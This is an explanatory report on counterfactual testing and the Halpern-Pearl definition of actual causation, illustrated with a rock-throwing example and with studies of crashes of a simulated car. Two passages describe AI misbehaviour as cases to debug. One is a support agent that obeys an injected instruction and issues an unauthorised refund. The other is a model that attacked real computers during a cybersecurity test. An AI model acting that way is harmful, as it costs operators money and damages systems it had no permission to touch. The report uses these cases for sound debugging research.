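# Counterfactual Oracles: Testing What Caused a Black-Box System's Output

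## What it means to ask whether variables caused an output

A counterfactual oracle is anything that, given a hypothetical change to a system, reports whether the outcome under study would still have occurred. Engineers and researchers need one when a system has produced a single bad output and they want to know what caused it. The system might be a self-driving car that hit an obstacle, a program that crashed, or an AI agent that did something it should not have done. A log or transcript can show what happened. It cannot by itself show whether the output would have gone away had some part of the story been different, and a claim about causes depends on exactly that. (The phrase "counterfactual oracle" also names an unrelated design for a question-answering AI, whose developers would train it only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.)

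*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a typical case. A customer-support agent built on a large language model receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The developer has the full transcript but still has to work out which step to fix. Asking another language model to name the step from the transcript works poorly. The best accuracy Shah cites on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, is about 14%. Shah proposes changing a step, running the agent forward from there, and checking whether the refund still goes out.

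### Causes of one event

Questions of this kind concern actual causation, the causes of one particular event, rather than general (or "type") causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that one man's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, distinguish the factors that contribute to a kind of outcome, which general causation concerns, from the facts that brought about a particular outcome, which actual causation concerns.

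Knowing what generally causes an outcome is not enough to tell what caused it in a particular case. Faulty brakes cause accidents, but a car with faulty brakes may have crashed because its driver was drunk. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP do examine particular cases, estimating how much each input influenced one prediction of a machine-learning model. But Reyd and colleagues, following earlier work by Tim Miller, argue that a list of weighted contributions is not an explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want a few facts that made the difference.

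### Variables, equations and interventions

Researchers use a structural causal model to define precisely what "made the difference" means. The model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and from factors outside the model. For the refund agent, the variables could be the customer's message, the agent's action at each step, the result of each tool call, and whether the money left the account.

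In each equation, the variables on the right determine the variable on the left, not the other way around. Halpern uses the example X = U + Y, where U is an outside factor. If U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5, but forcing X to be 9 leaves Y at 3.

The context is the set of values that all the outside factors take in the case under study. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every other variable, because one can solve the equations in order, from causes to effects. The context also includes any random draws, so a system that uses them can produce different outcomes from what looks like the same starting point.

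An intervention forces chosen variables to chosen values, whatever would normally have set them. In the model, this means striking out the equation for each chosen variable, writing a constant in its place, and solving again. Every other equation stays as it was, and so does the context. The standard notation is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] T

which reads: in model M and context u, the outcome T would occur if one forced X to take the value x. With ¬T in place of T, the outcome would not occur, and the intervention *cancels* it.

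### The but-for test

Lawyers have long tested whether A caused B by asking whether B would have happened but for A. In the notation above, X = x is a but-for cause of T if X = x and T actually occurred and there is some other value x′ for which (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬T.

The but-for test works well in many cases. Suppose a forest burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match, and it would not have burned if either had been absent. Each is then a but-for cause of the fire.

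The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Almost everyone would call her throw the cause, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

The example needs five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

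- ST = st (Suzy throws if the outside factor st is 1)
- BT = bt (Billy throws if the outside factor bt is 1)
- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

In the actual context, st and bt are both 1. Solving the equations under several interventions gives the following.

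| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SH ← 0, BH ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottle shatters when Suzy does not throw, and it shatters when Billy does not throw. By the but-for test, neither throw caused anything.

### Halpern's modified definition

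In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and this report uses that modified version. Let X be a set of one or more variables whose actual values are x. Then X = x is an actual cause of T in (M, u) if three conditions hold.

**AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ T. The candidate cause and the outcome both really occurred.

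**AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬T. That is, some change to the candidate cause would prevent the outcome if the variables in W were held at their actual values.

**AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies both AC1 and AC2. Halpern points out that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

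The variables in W are the witness. Halpern also includes their values and the new setting x′ in the witness. If W is empty, AC2 becomes the but-for test, so any individual fact that passes that test is also an actual cause.

Suzy's throw now qualifies as a cause. Her throw and the shattering both occurred, which satisfies AC1. AC2 holds with Billy's miss, BH = 0, as the witness. If we keep BH at this actual value and set ST to 0, no rock hits and the bottle survives, as the fourth row of the table shows. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single variable. Suzy's hit, SH = 1, is also a cause, with the same witness.

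Billy's throw does not qualify as a cause. Suzy threw and her rock hit, so the bottle still breaks when BT is set to 0, whichever other variables are chosen as the witness and held at their actual values.

Under this definition, the throw and the resulting hit are therefore separate causes of the bottle shattering. The refund case is similar. In a simple chain, blocking either the decision to refund or the call that issued the money would have stopped the payment, so both are actual causes. Shah calls it a category error to blame the call, because it followed mechanically from the decision. That may well be the right advice about what to repair, but it depends on a further judgment about where in the chain to make the repair. The definition does rule out the polite confirmation as a cause, because it came after the payment.

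The 2015 version differs from its predecessors because AC2 lets an analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. The earlier versions let an analyst set them to values they never had, for example by supposing that Billy does not throw, and then needed an extra clause to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause too. That clause did not always work. In one counterexample to the 2001 version, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with a different gun. The 2001 definition makes A's loading of the unused gun a cause of the death because it allows the analyst to consider a world in which B shoots and C does not. The 2005 revision fixed this case, and the 2015 version excludes it more directly because an analyst testing A's action cannot change the fact that B did not shoot.

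A drawback is that some causes come only as a group. In a variant of the forest fire example, either the lightning or the match would have been enough. Removing one leaves the fire burning, even when the other is held at its actual value. Only changing both prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause."

Some work on explaining machine-learning models still follows the older convention, and the two conventions can yield different causes for the same system. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, describes a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs. Changing the second input alone does not alter the output, nor does changing the third and fourth together, but changing all three does. Bertossi counts the second input by itself as an actual cause, with strength 1/3 because it needs two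 other changes to have an effect. Under the modified definition, the three inputs would form a single joint cause, provided no smaller group among them flips the output. Comparing two lists of "actual causes" therefore requires knowing which convention produced each.

Halpern does not claim to have proved the 2015 definition right, and doubts that anyone could argue convincingly that a definition of causation is the right one. The best available argument for the definition is that it is useful, and later work has found it so. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, chose it because it is conceptually clear and because checking a candidate cause takes less computation than under the original definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it for similar reasons, adding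 that it avoids known problems with backups like Billy and with spurious causes.

The definition's verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. For example, in the model of the fire that either lightning or a match could have started, we can add a variable for "the match started the fire without any lightning." Its actual value is 0, since there was lightning. If we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause, although nothing about the forest has changed. Halpern regards this as a strength, because whoever adds the variable has shown an interest in whether lightning was responsible. For anyone investigating a failure, the choice of variables is therefore part of the question, and two careful investigators who choose differently can reach different answers without either making a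 mistake.

### The oracle

Checking AC2 does not require anyone to read the equations. It requires only a way to find out, for a given intervention, whether the outcome still occurs. Reyd and colleagues isolate this as a function from interventions to yes or no. Write an intervention e as a list of variables and the values to force on them. Then

oracle(e) = 1 if (M, u) ⊨ [e] T, and oracle(e) = 0 if (M, u) ⊨ [e] ¬T.

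A 1 means the outcome still occurs, and a 0 means the intervention cancels it. Each call to this function is a query, which can change some variables from their actual values and hold others fixed at theirs. The changed variables form the candidate cause, and the held variables form the witness. In the rock example, the query BT ← 0 returns 1 and reveals no cause. The query SH ← 0, BH ← 0 returns 0. Only SH has changed from its actual value, so Suzy's hit is the cause and Billy's miss is the witness.

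A single 0 establishes only AC2. The record of what happened establishes AC1. If a candidate has more than one variable, establishing AC3 takes further queries to show that no smaller set would be enough, and the number of possible queries grows very quickly with the number of variables.

Using an oracle requires less information than a full causal model. Earlier exact methods needed every equation and handled only yes-or-no variables. The basic search algorithm of Reyd and colleagues needs only the list of variables, their possible values, the oracle, and a rough measure of how close an intervention comes to cancelling the outcome. It does not need the causal graph, the diagram of direct effects between variables. Their second algorithm uses the graph, usually to make fewer queries.

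An investigator can do without the equations but still needs an oracle that accepts interventions on the variables that would serve as witnesses. Suppose an oracle for the broken bottle accepted interventions only on the two throws. It would return 1 with Suzy's throw removed, 1 with Billy's removed, and 0 with both removed. The answers are the same for both children, exactly as in the fire that either source could have started, so an investigator could identify only the pair of throws as a cause. To separate Suzy from Billy, the oracle must also be able to hold Billy's miss in place. That query describes an odd world, where Suzy never throws and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses anyway. As Reyd and colleagues acknowledge, an oracle has to cover interventions that nobody has ever observed, including unrealistic ones.

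Four kinds of oracle are in use. The first is the real system itself. In September 2026, Anthropic investigated how one of its Claude models came to attack real computers during a cybersecurity test by re-running the model from chosen points in the transcript, with altered evidence, to see whether its actions changed. The second is a simulator that replaces the system's surroundings. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues removed obstacles from a simulated track and checked whether a car with a neural-network controller still crashed in the same way. The third is a learned model that predicts what would have followed a different action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) finds that current models of road scenes do not use what actually happened next, so they predict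 a general future that fits the action but not necessarily the episode. The fourth is a set of equations, which a person can write by hand, as with Suzy and Billy, or derive from code or a formal description of the system, and then solve to answer each query.

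## What a single counterfactual test has to specify

Before querying the oracle, an investigator has to decide which variables the test may change, which values will replace the actual ones, and what counts as the outcome still occurring. A poor decision on any of these can produce a wrong explanation even if the oracle answers every query correctly.

Two studies of a simulated car illustrate the problem. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, worked out how to specify the test, and Yaacov and colleagues extended their method a few months later. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls a physical machine.)

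### The car and its crash

LiteRacer is an open-source simulator in which a car drives along a track with round obstacles. A lidar sensor, which measures distances with a laser, scans the track near the car. A neural network receives the scans and the current steering angle, then sets the car's acceleration and how fast the steering angle changes. Its developers trained it to reach the end of any track without a collision. The car still crashes sometimes, and the researchers want to know which obstacles caused the crash.

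They turn a crash into a test in four steps.

1. Give each obstacle an on/off variable. A value of 1 leaves the obstacle where it stood in the crash, and 0 takes it off the track.
2. Freeze the shape and width of the track.
3. Define an outcome variable, O, which equals 1 if a run ends in the same failure as the original and 0 if it does not.
4. For each query, place the chosen obstacles on the track, run the simulator once from the original starting state, and record O.

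One run per query is enough because the track, the obstacles and the starting state fully determine the car's path in this simulation.

The causal model behind the test has only two layers, the obstacles and the outcome O, and no obstacle affects another. The equation for O includes the sensor, the network and the physics of the car. Nobody has to write this equation down because the simulator evaluates it.

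### Which variables the test may change

Elimelech and colleagues had several reasons to hold the track fixed. An obstacle can be removed, but every track has a shape, so no value of "shape" could stand for its absence. The simulator also positions obstacles relative to the track, so bending the track would move all of them. Finally, the researchers say that a crash on a different track is arguably a different type of failure. These are good reasons, but they mean that the track can never appear among the causes. Every explanation applies only to the track that was tested, and an engineer who suspects that a bend was too tight for the controller cannot use this test to find out.

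The on/off variables raise a different problem, because some obstacles may have played no part in the original run. In one of the researchers' scenes, the car crashed before its sensor had picked up the third and fourth obstacles. Those two cannot have influenced the crash, but a careless test could still count them as causes. If we remove the obstacles near the start, the car drives further, meets the distant ones for the first time, and may well hit one.

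Elimelech and colleagues therefore allow only observed obstacles into an explanation. They keep unobserved obstacles in the model because these can still affect an altered run and so prevent a candidate from qualifying as an explanation. This requires the simulator to report which obstacles the car observed, whereas a bare oracle returns only yes or no.

The set-up also assumes that the investigator can switch each variable off independently. That is reasonable for obstacles but often not for events in a sequence. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose multi-organ failure leads to cardiac arrest and then death. Switching off the cardiac arrest while leaving the organ failure in place might flip a model's prediction, but it contradicts the fact that the organ failure led to the arrest. Their method lets each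 event depend on all earlier ones and considers only sequences that the process could actually produce. It therefore does not use witnesses, because holding a later event at its actual value could block the effect of the change or create an impossible sequence.

### What replaces the actual value

Switching a variable off requires a neutral value that represents its absence. For an obstacle, removal is a natural choice, but other inputs have no obvious neutral value. Researchers who explain image classifiers have found that the choice of this value can determine the explanation.

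To test what caused an image classifier's output, researchers often hide some pixels and check whether the label stays the same. They replace the hidden pixels with a value meant to be neutral, commonly black, but a classifier may treat a black patch as evidence of something. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used several masking values to look for the smallest set of pixels that a network would still label "ibex." Each value led to a different set, and none of the sets overlapped with the ibex. Across three networks and three collections of images, no masking value was consistently the best. The paper proposes switching off the parts of the network that process the hidden pixels. This removes the need for a neutral value, but it requires access to the network's internals, and the paper's implementation works only for convolutional networks.

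*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difficulty arises even for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so it does not come from the complexity of neural networks. The paper studies a common way to grade explanation methods, which is to replace inputs in the order a method ranks them, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly the model's output falls. One group of methods gets the best possible grade when inputs are replaced with zero, and a different group does when they are replaced with their original values plus random noise.

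In a linear model, setting input i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, while adding noise of size ξ changes it by wᵢξ. Suppose the first input is 10 with a weight of 1, and the second is 1 with a weight of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 10 and 5, so the first input matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 2.5 on average, so the second matters more. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects, so an investigator has to decide which effect to measure.

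Knowledge of the subject can rule out some replacement values. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, points out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. A neutral value can also create an input unlike any the system has processed, a problem that a later section covers.

### What counts as the same outcome

A counterfactual test of a car crash has to specify how the car crashed, not only that it crashed. In one scene, Elimelech and colleagues removed the second obstacle and the car still crashed, but in a different way. An investigator who counts any crash as the same outcome would conclude that the second obstacle made no difference, even though removing it prevented the original crash and led to a new one.

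At the other extreme, one could require the car to follow exactly the same path. Paths are continuous, so even a tiny change to the scene can alter the path slightly. Almost no altered run would then count as the same, and the search for a smaller set of obstacles that reproduces the outcome would fail. A test for necessity would instead pass too easily, because if removing an obstacle shifted the car by a millimeter, the removal would appear to "prevent" the outcome.

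Elimelech and colleagues choose something in between and group crashes by the obstacle the car hits. A status function returns 1 if the car completes the track and −i if it crashes on or close to obstacle i. O is 1 when the altered run and the original have the same status. They say that the user should define this grouping, and no general rule can replace that judgment. Grouping crashes by speed of impact would be just as legitimate and could yield different causes.

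Software developers face the same decision when they use automated tools to shrink a program that triggers a bug. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes a check that requires the shrunken program to still compile and to trigger the same internal error, identified by the exception's name and message. A check that matches only a message can accept a program that no longer has the bug. *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) covers a tool for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The tool's users can write a script that prints "bug remains" whenever the fault is present. The tool could have shrunk the whole file to a single command that prints those words, so its developers had to prevent it from changing the script.

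When crashes are grouped by obstacle and the car hit obstacle 6, removing obstacle 6 always prevents "a crash into obstacle 6." That answer is correct but useless, so in their experiments Yaacov and colleagues did not allow the method to remove the obstacle the car had hit.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Once the test is specified, we can use it to find which obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash, or which would have to be removed to prevent it. Let V be the set of on/off variables. Let u₁ be the context in which every obstacle is present, as in the original crash, and u₀ the context in which the track is empty.

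A set S ⊆ V is a sufficient explanation if

(M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1] (O = 1)

and no smaller part of S satisfies the same condition. In words, the investigator starts with an empty track, puts back only the obstacles in S, and gets the original crash.

A set N ⊆ V is a necessary explanation if

(M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0] (O = 0)

and no smaller part of N satisfies the same condition. Here the investigator starts with the full scene, takes away only the obstacles in N, and the original crash no longer happens.

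Elimelech and colleagues used only the first definition. Yaacov and colleagues added the second after observing that a set that reproduces a failure may be no help in preventing it. In their example, the car crashes into obstacle 6, and the simulator gives these results:

| Obstacles on the track | Original crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
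| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation of the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so that pair is a necessary explanation. The pair is not sufficient, since the car does not crash on a track with only those two obstacles.

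In this model, a necessary explanation is also an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The witness makes no difference, because the other obstacles stay where they are whether or not we hold them fixed. But obstacles 1 and 3 act as backups for each other, and the model is too simple to include a variable between the obstacles and the crash that would distinguish them, such as whether the car swerved at obstacle 3. We can therefore identify only the pair as a cause, as with an oracle that controls only Suzy's and Billy's throws.

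A complete list of sufficient sets reveals the necessary ones if each sufficient set must guarantee the output whatever values all the other inputs take. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reviews explanations that meet this stricter definition. Each minimal sufficient set is then also a minimal set that shares at least one member with every necessary set. The car studies check sufficiency against only one background, the empty track, so this relationship may not hold.

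A scene in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation for the crash. Yet removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Without obstacle 0, the car must have taken a different path around the remaining obstacles.

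Image classifiers behave the same way. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that a network labels "ladybug" when shown alone. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt, even though the network labels the full photograph "ladybug." They also define a stronger kind of sufficient explanation, which must work against several backgrounds. Yaacov and colleagues suggest using sufficient sets to generate more examples of a rare failure, by keeping the obstacles in the set and varying the rest of the scene. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but each new scene still needs its own run, because an added obstacle might prevent the crash.

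### Degree of responsibility and the guided search

With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so testing all of them becomes impractical as n grows. Both car studies use degree of responsibility, a measure of how much a cause matters, to choose which subsets to test first. Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. The measure does not depend on intentions or moral fault.

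For the car, an obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. In the example above, obstacle 6 has a degree of 1, and obstacles 1 and 3 each have 1/2. The strength of 1/3 in Bertossi's classifier example follows the same logic.

Computing exact values would require the search that the researchers want to avoid, so they estimate the values from random samples. The algorithm of Elimelech and colleagues finds a sufficient explanation as follows.

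1. Remove a random selection of the observed obstacles, run the simulator, and repeat this m times.
2. Keep each selection whose removal changed the outcome, unless it contains a smaller selection that also did.
3. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that contains it, or 0 if none does.
4. Start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of score until the original crash returns.
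5. As an option, test every subset of the obstacles added so far and keep the smallest that still reproduces the crash.

The scores affect only the order in which the algorithm tries obstacles. A poor estimate wastes runs, but the final set still reproduces the crash because in the worst case step 4 puts every obstacle back. Step 5 ensures that the set contains no unnecessary obstacles. A smaller explanation could still exist among obstacles that the algorithm never added.

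Elimelech and colleagues tested the algorithm on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulator runs, including step 5.

| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

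With 200 samples, the guided search takes more runs than the exhaustive search in scenes with 6 or 9 obstacles and fewer in scenes with 12 or 15. With 15 obstacles and only 100 samples, the scores were poor, so the algorithm had to add a median of 9.5 obstacles before the crash returned, and testing all subsets of such a large set took more runs than the exhaustive search. In every group, the guided search with step 5 found explanations with the same median size as the exhaustive search, two or three obstacles. Without step 5, the guided search with 200 samples took only 205 to 207 runs in total, but its explanations contained a median of 5 to 7.5 obstacles.

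The large saving at 15 obstacles deserves some caution. The exhaustive search tests every subset of the observed obstacles, so the number of tests in any scene is a power of two. The median of 1,152 is the midpoint between 256 and 2,048, so the car observed 8 obstacles in one of the two middle scenes and 11 in the other. In the scene with 8 obstacles, there are only 256 subsets to test, so drawing 200 samples would eliminate most of the possible saving.

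The exhaustive search was also easy to beat because it kept running after it found an explanation. A search that tested smaller subsets first and stopped at the first success would need at most 232 runs to find a three-obstacle explanation among 11 observed obstacles, fewer than the guided search's median of 399.

The second car study used this tougher comparison. Yaacov and colleagues looked for necessary explanations, so their algorithm starts with the full scene and removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes. Their exhaustive search tests subsets in order of size and stops at the first that works. They used 100 crashes from each of 12 tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. There were 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed.

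With 50 samples, the guided search needed fewer runs for every combination of track and number of obstacles. The reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 447 to 97. On MetaDrive's curved road with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find an explanation if removing all the obstacles prevents the crash. The researchers did not allow the obstacle that the car hit to be removed, so their experiments needed the stronger assumption that this obstacle alone would not have caused the crash.

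### From an explanation to a repaired scene

A necessary explanation shows which obstacles to change, but an engineer may also want a specific scene, as close as possible to the original, in which the failure does not occur. To generate such scenes, Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulator runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to randomly move the obstacles in those explanations.

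They compared this approach with random changes to the whole scene and with a method called DeCaF. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) developed DeCaF for systems whose inputs are signals over time. One of the paper's examples is an automatic transmission in which certain throttle and brake signals push the engine above 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF learns from earlier runs to predict whether an input will pass or fail, looks for a passing input close to the failing one, and then checks it in the simulator. In its best configuration, it repaired an average of 82% of failing inputs across three systems. It classifies outcomes only as pass or fail, so it does not distinguish between types of failure.

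In LiteRacer, the necessary-explanation method and random search both succeeded every time with a budget of 400 runs, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. On its straight road, with a budget of 200 runs, the necessary-explanation method succeeded in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the number of obstacles, compared with 35% to 50% for random search and 30% to 45% for DeCaF.

The necessary-explanation method also kept the repaired scenes closer to the originals. Among crashes that all three methods could repair with 400 runs, it made the smallest changes on average in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. DeCaF usually came second.

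This is good evidence that finding the causes first makes it easier to find a small repair. It is weaker evidence against DeCaF, which needs plenty of data to learn from. Ghazal and colleagues generated its training data with up to 15,000 runs per requirement (up to 50 searches of up to 300 simulated inputs each), so a budget of 100 to 400 runs gives DeCaF very little. The comparison is still fair for an engineer who has one crash to explain and no archive of past tests, because that engineer would have just as little data.

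The definition of the outcome also matters. Yaacov and colleagues describe the task as finding a scene in which the car passes, but they define a valid repair as one that avoids the original failure. Under that definition, a scene in which the car misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 9 would count as a valid repair.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

With on/off variables, every change counts as equally large. In the scene where obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 or 9 prevents the crash. All five therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the ranking can't be used to choose which to try first.

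In their study of continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues replace each on/off variable with the obstacle's coordinates, so that a test can shift an obstacle as well as remove it. They also choose a measure of distance, d, between the altered scene and the original. A set of obstacles is now a cause if changing their positions prevents the crash and no part of the set could do so with a smaller total change. The degree of responsibility of an obstacle becomes

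1 / (1 + d),

where d is the distance to the closest altered scene that prevents the crash by changing a cause that includes the obstacle. If d simply counts the obstacles that change, the definition of a cause reduces to the on/off version.

With ordinary straight-line distance and 200 samples, the five tied obstacles separate:

| Obstacle | On/off responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility |
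|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |

The three obstacles that make up the sufficient explanation now have the highest scores. Obstacle 8's score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and obstacle 0's score of 0.36 to about 1.78, so a much smaller change was enough when it involved obstacle 8.

The researchers tested the new scores on the same two simulators, in scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles. Searches using the new scores consistently needed fewer runs to find a sufficient explanation than searches using the on/off scores. The new scores were also better at placing the members of all the possible explanations near the top of the ranking, except on MetaDrive's straight road with 10 obstacles, where the two kinds of score tied.

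The investigator also has to specify how to measure distance. When the researchers repeated their experiments with a second measure, which compares the overall layout of the obstacles rather than tracking each one, most of the advantage remained. The scores still depend on the units, though. Doubling every distance would lower obstacle 8's score from 0.90 to about 0.82 and obstacle 0's from 0.36 to about 0.22. The order would stay the same, so the scores can guide a search within one scene, but they are comparable between studies only if both measured distance in the same way.

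## Finding the causes with few tests

After specifying a test, an investigator still has to choose which queries to make. In each query, the investigator can change a yes-or-no variable, hold it at its actual value, or leave it alone so that its equation sets it. With n such variables, there are 3ⁿ possible interventions. The broken bottle example has four variables besides the outcome, so there are 81 possible interventions. Ten variables give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The total grows even faster when variables have more than two possible values, because a variable with d values has d + 1 options.

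The simulated car had only 2ⁿ, because holding an obstacle in place made no difference. In other systems, a search that never holds variables in place can miss causes such as Suzy's throw.

### How hard it is to check one candidate

Checking a candidate under the 2015 definition means checking both AC2 (some change to the candidate cancels the outcome) and AC3 (no smaller set would do). A single query can confirm that AC2 holds once the new values and the witness are given, although finding them may take a very long search. Computer scientists call problems of this kind NP. A single query can refute AC3, given a smaller set that also cancels the outcome, along with that set's new values and witness.

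The class D₁ᴾ contains problems that combine one question of each kind. Woydt and colleagues describe checking a candidate as D₁ᴾ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. Reyd and colleagues call it NP-complete. The right label depends on the candidate's size. If the candidate has only one variable, AC3 holds automatically, because an intervention that changes nothing cannot cancel the outcome, so only the NP question remains. When candidates can be any size, D₁ᴾ-complete is the more accurate label.

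The original 2001 definition is harder to check. Its extra clause requires the outcome to persist under many combinations of other settings, so confirming even a fully specified witness can take many queries. Woydt and colleagues give its complexity class as Σ₂ᴾ, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

No known algorithm solves every problem in these classes quickly. But these are worst-case results, and a search can do much better if the system has a helpful structure or if the investigator can tolerate missing some causes.

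### Beam search

Reyd and colleagues' basic algorithm adapts beam search, a standard technique that builds solutions piece by piece and keeps only a fixed number, b, of partial solutions after each round. Their version has five steps.

1. **Expand.** In the first round, list every intervention that changes exactly one variable. In later rounds, take each intervention kept from the previous round and add one more variable, either changed or held.
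2. **Prune.** Drop any intervention whose changed variables include all the members of a cause already found.
3. **Query.** Ask the oracle about each remaining intervention.
4. **Record.** If an intervention cancels the outcome, its changed variables are a cause and its held variables are the witness, unless a smaller set of changed variables also worked. Do not expand it further.
5. **Select.** Score the interventions that did not cancel the outcome by how close they seem to have come, keep the best b, and start the next round.

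The search ends when nothing is left to expand or when it reaches a preset number of rounds. An investigator who wants only a smallest cause can also stop at the first success. Each round takes at most b × n × d queries, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of variables rather than exponentially.

In the rock-throwing example, suppose b is 3 and the score is the number of variables equal to 1, where lower is better. The first round tests four changes.

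| Change | Does the bottle shatter? | Variables equal to 1 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT ← 0 (Billy does not throw) | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| ST ← 0 (Suzy does not throw) | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| SH ← 0 (Suzy's rock misses) | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| BH ← 1 (Billy's rock hits) | Yes | 5 | No |

In the second round, the search extends each kept intervention by setting one of the three other variables to either of its two values. This gives 18 combinations, including three duplicates. Four different interventions save the bottle.

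| Intervention | Changed | Held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | ST | BH | Cause |
| SH ← 0, BH ← 0 | SH | BH | Cause |
| ST ← 0, BT ← 0 | ST, BT | None | Dropped, because ST alone is a cause |
| SH ← 0, BT ← 0 | SH, BT | None | Dropped, because SH alone is a cause |

The search can now ignore any intervention that changes Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit. The remaining interventions all remove Billy's throw and leave Suzy's rock on course, so the bottle still breaks. The search ends with the two causes in the table, which is the correct answer.

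A narrower beam could have produced a wrong answer. BT ← 0 and ST ← 0 tie for the best score in the first round. If b were 1 and the search kept only BT ← 0, the second round would find that the bottle survives when neither child throws, and also when Billy does not throw and Suzy's rock misses. The search would then report two joint causes, both including Billy's throw. Both satisfy AC2 but are not minimal, and the search would never have tried the smaller sets that show this. A narrow beam can therefore add variables that don't belong in a cause, as well as miss causes.

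### Choosing the score

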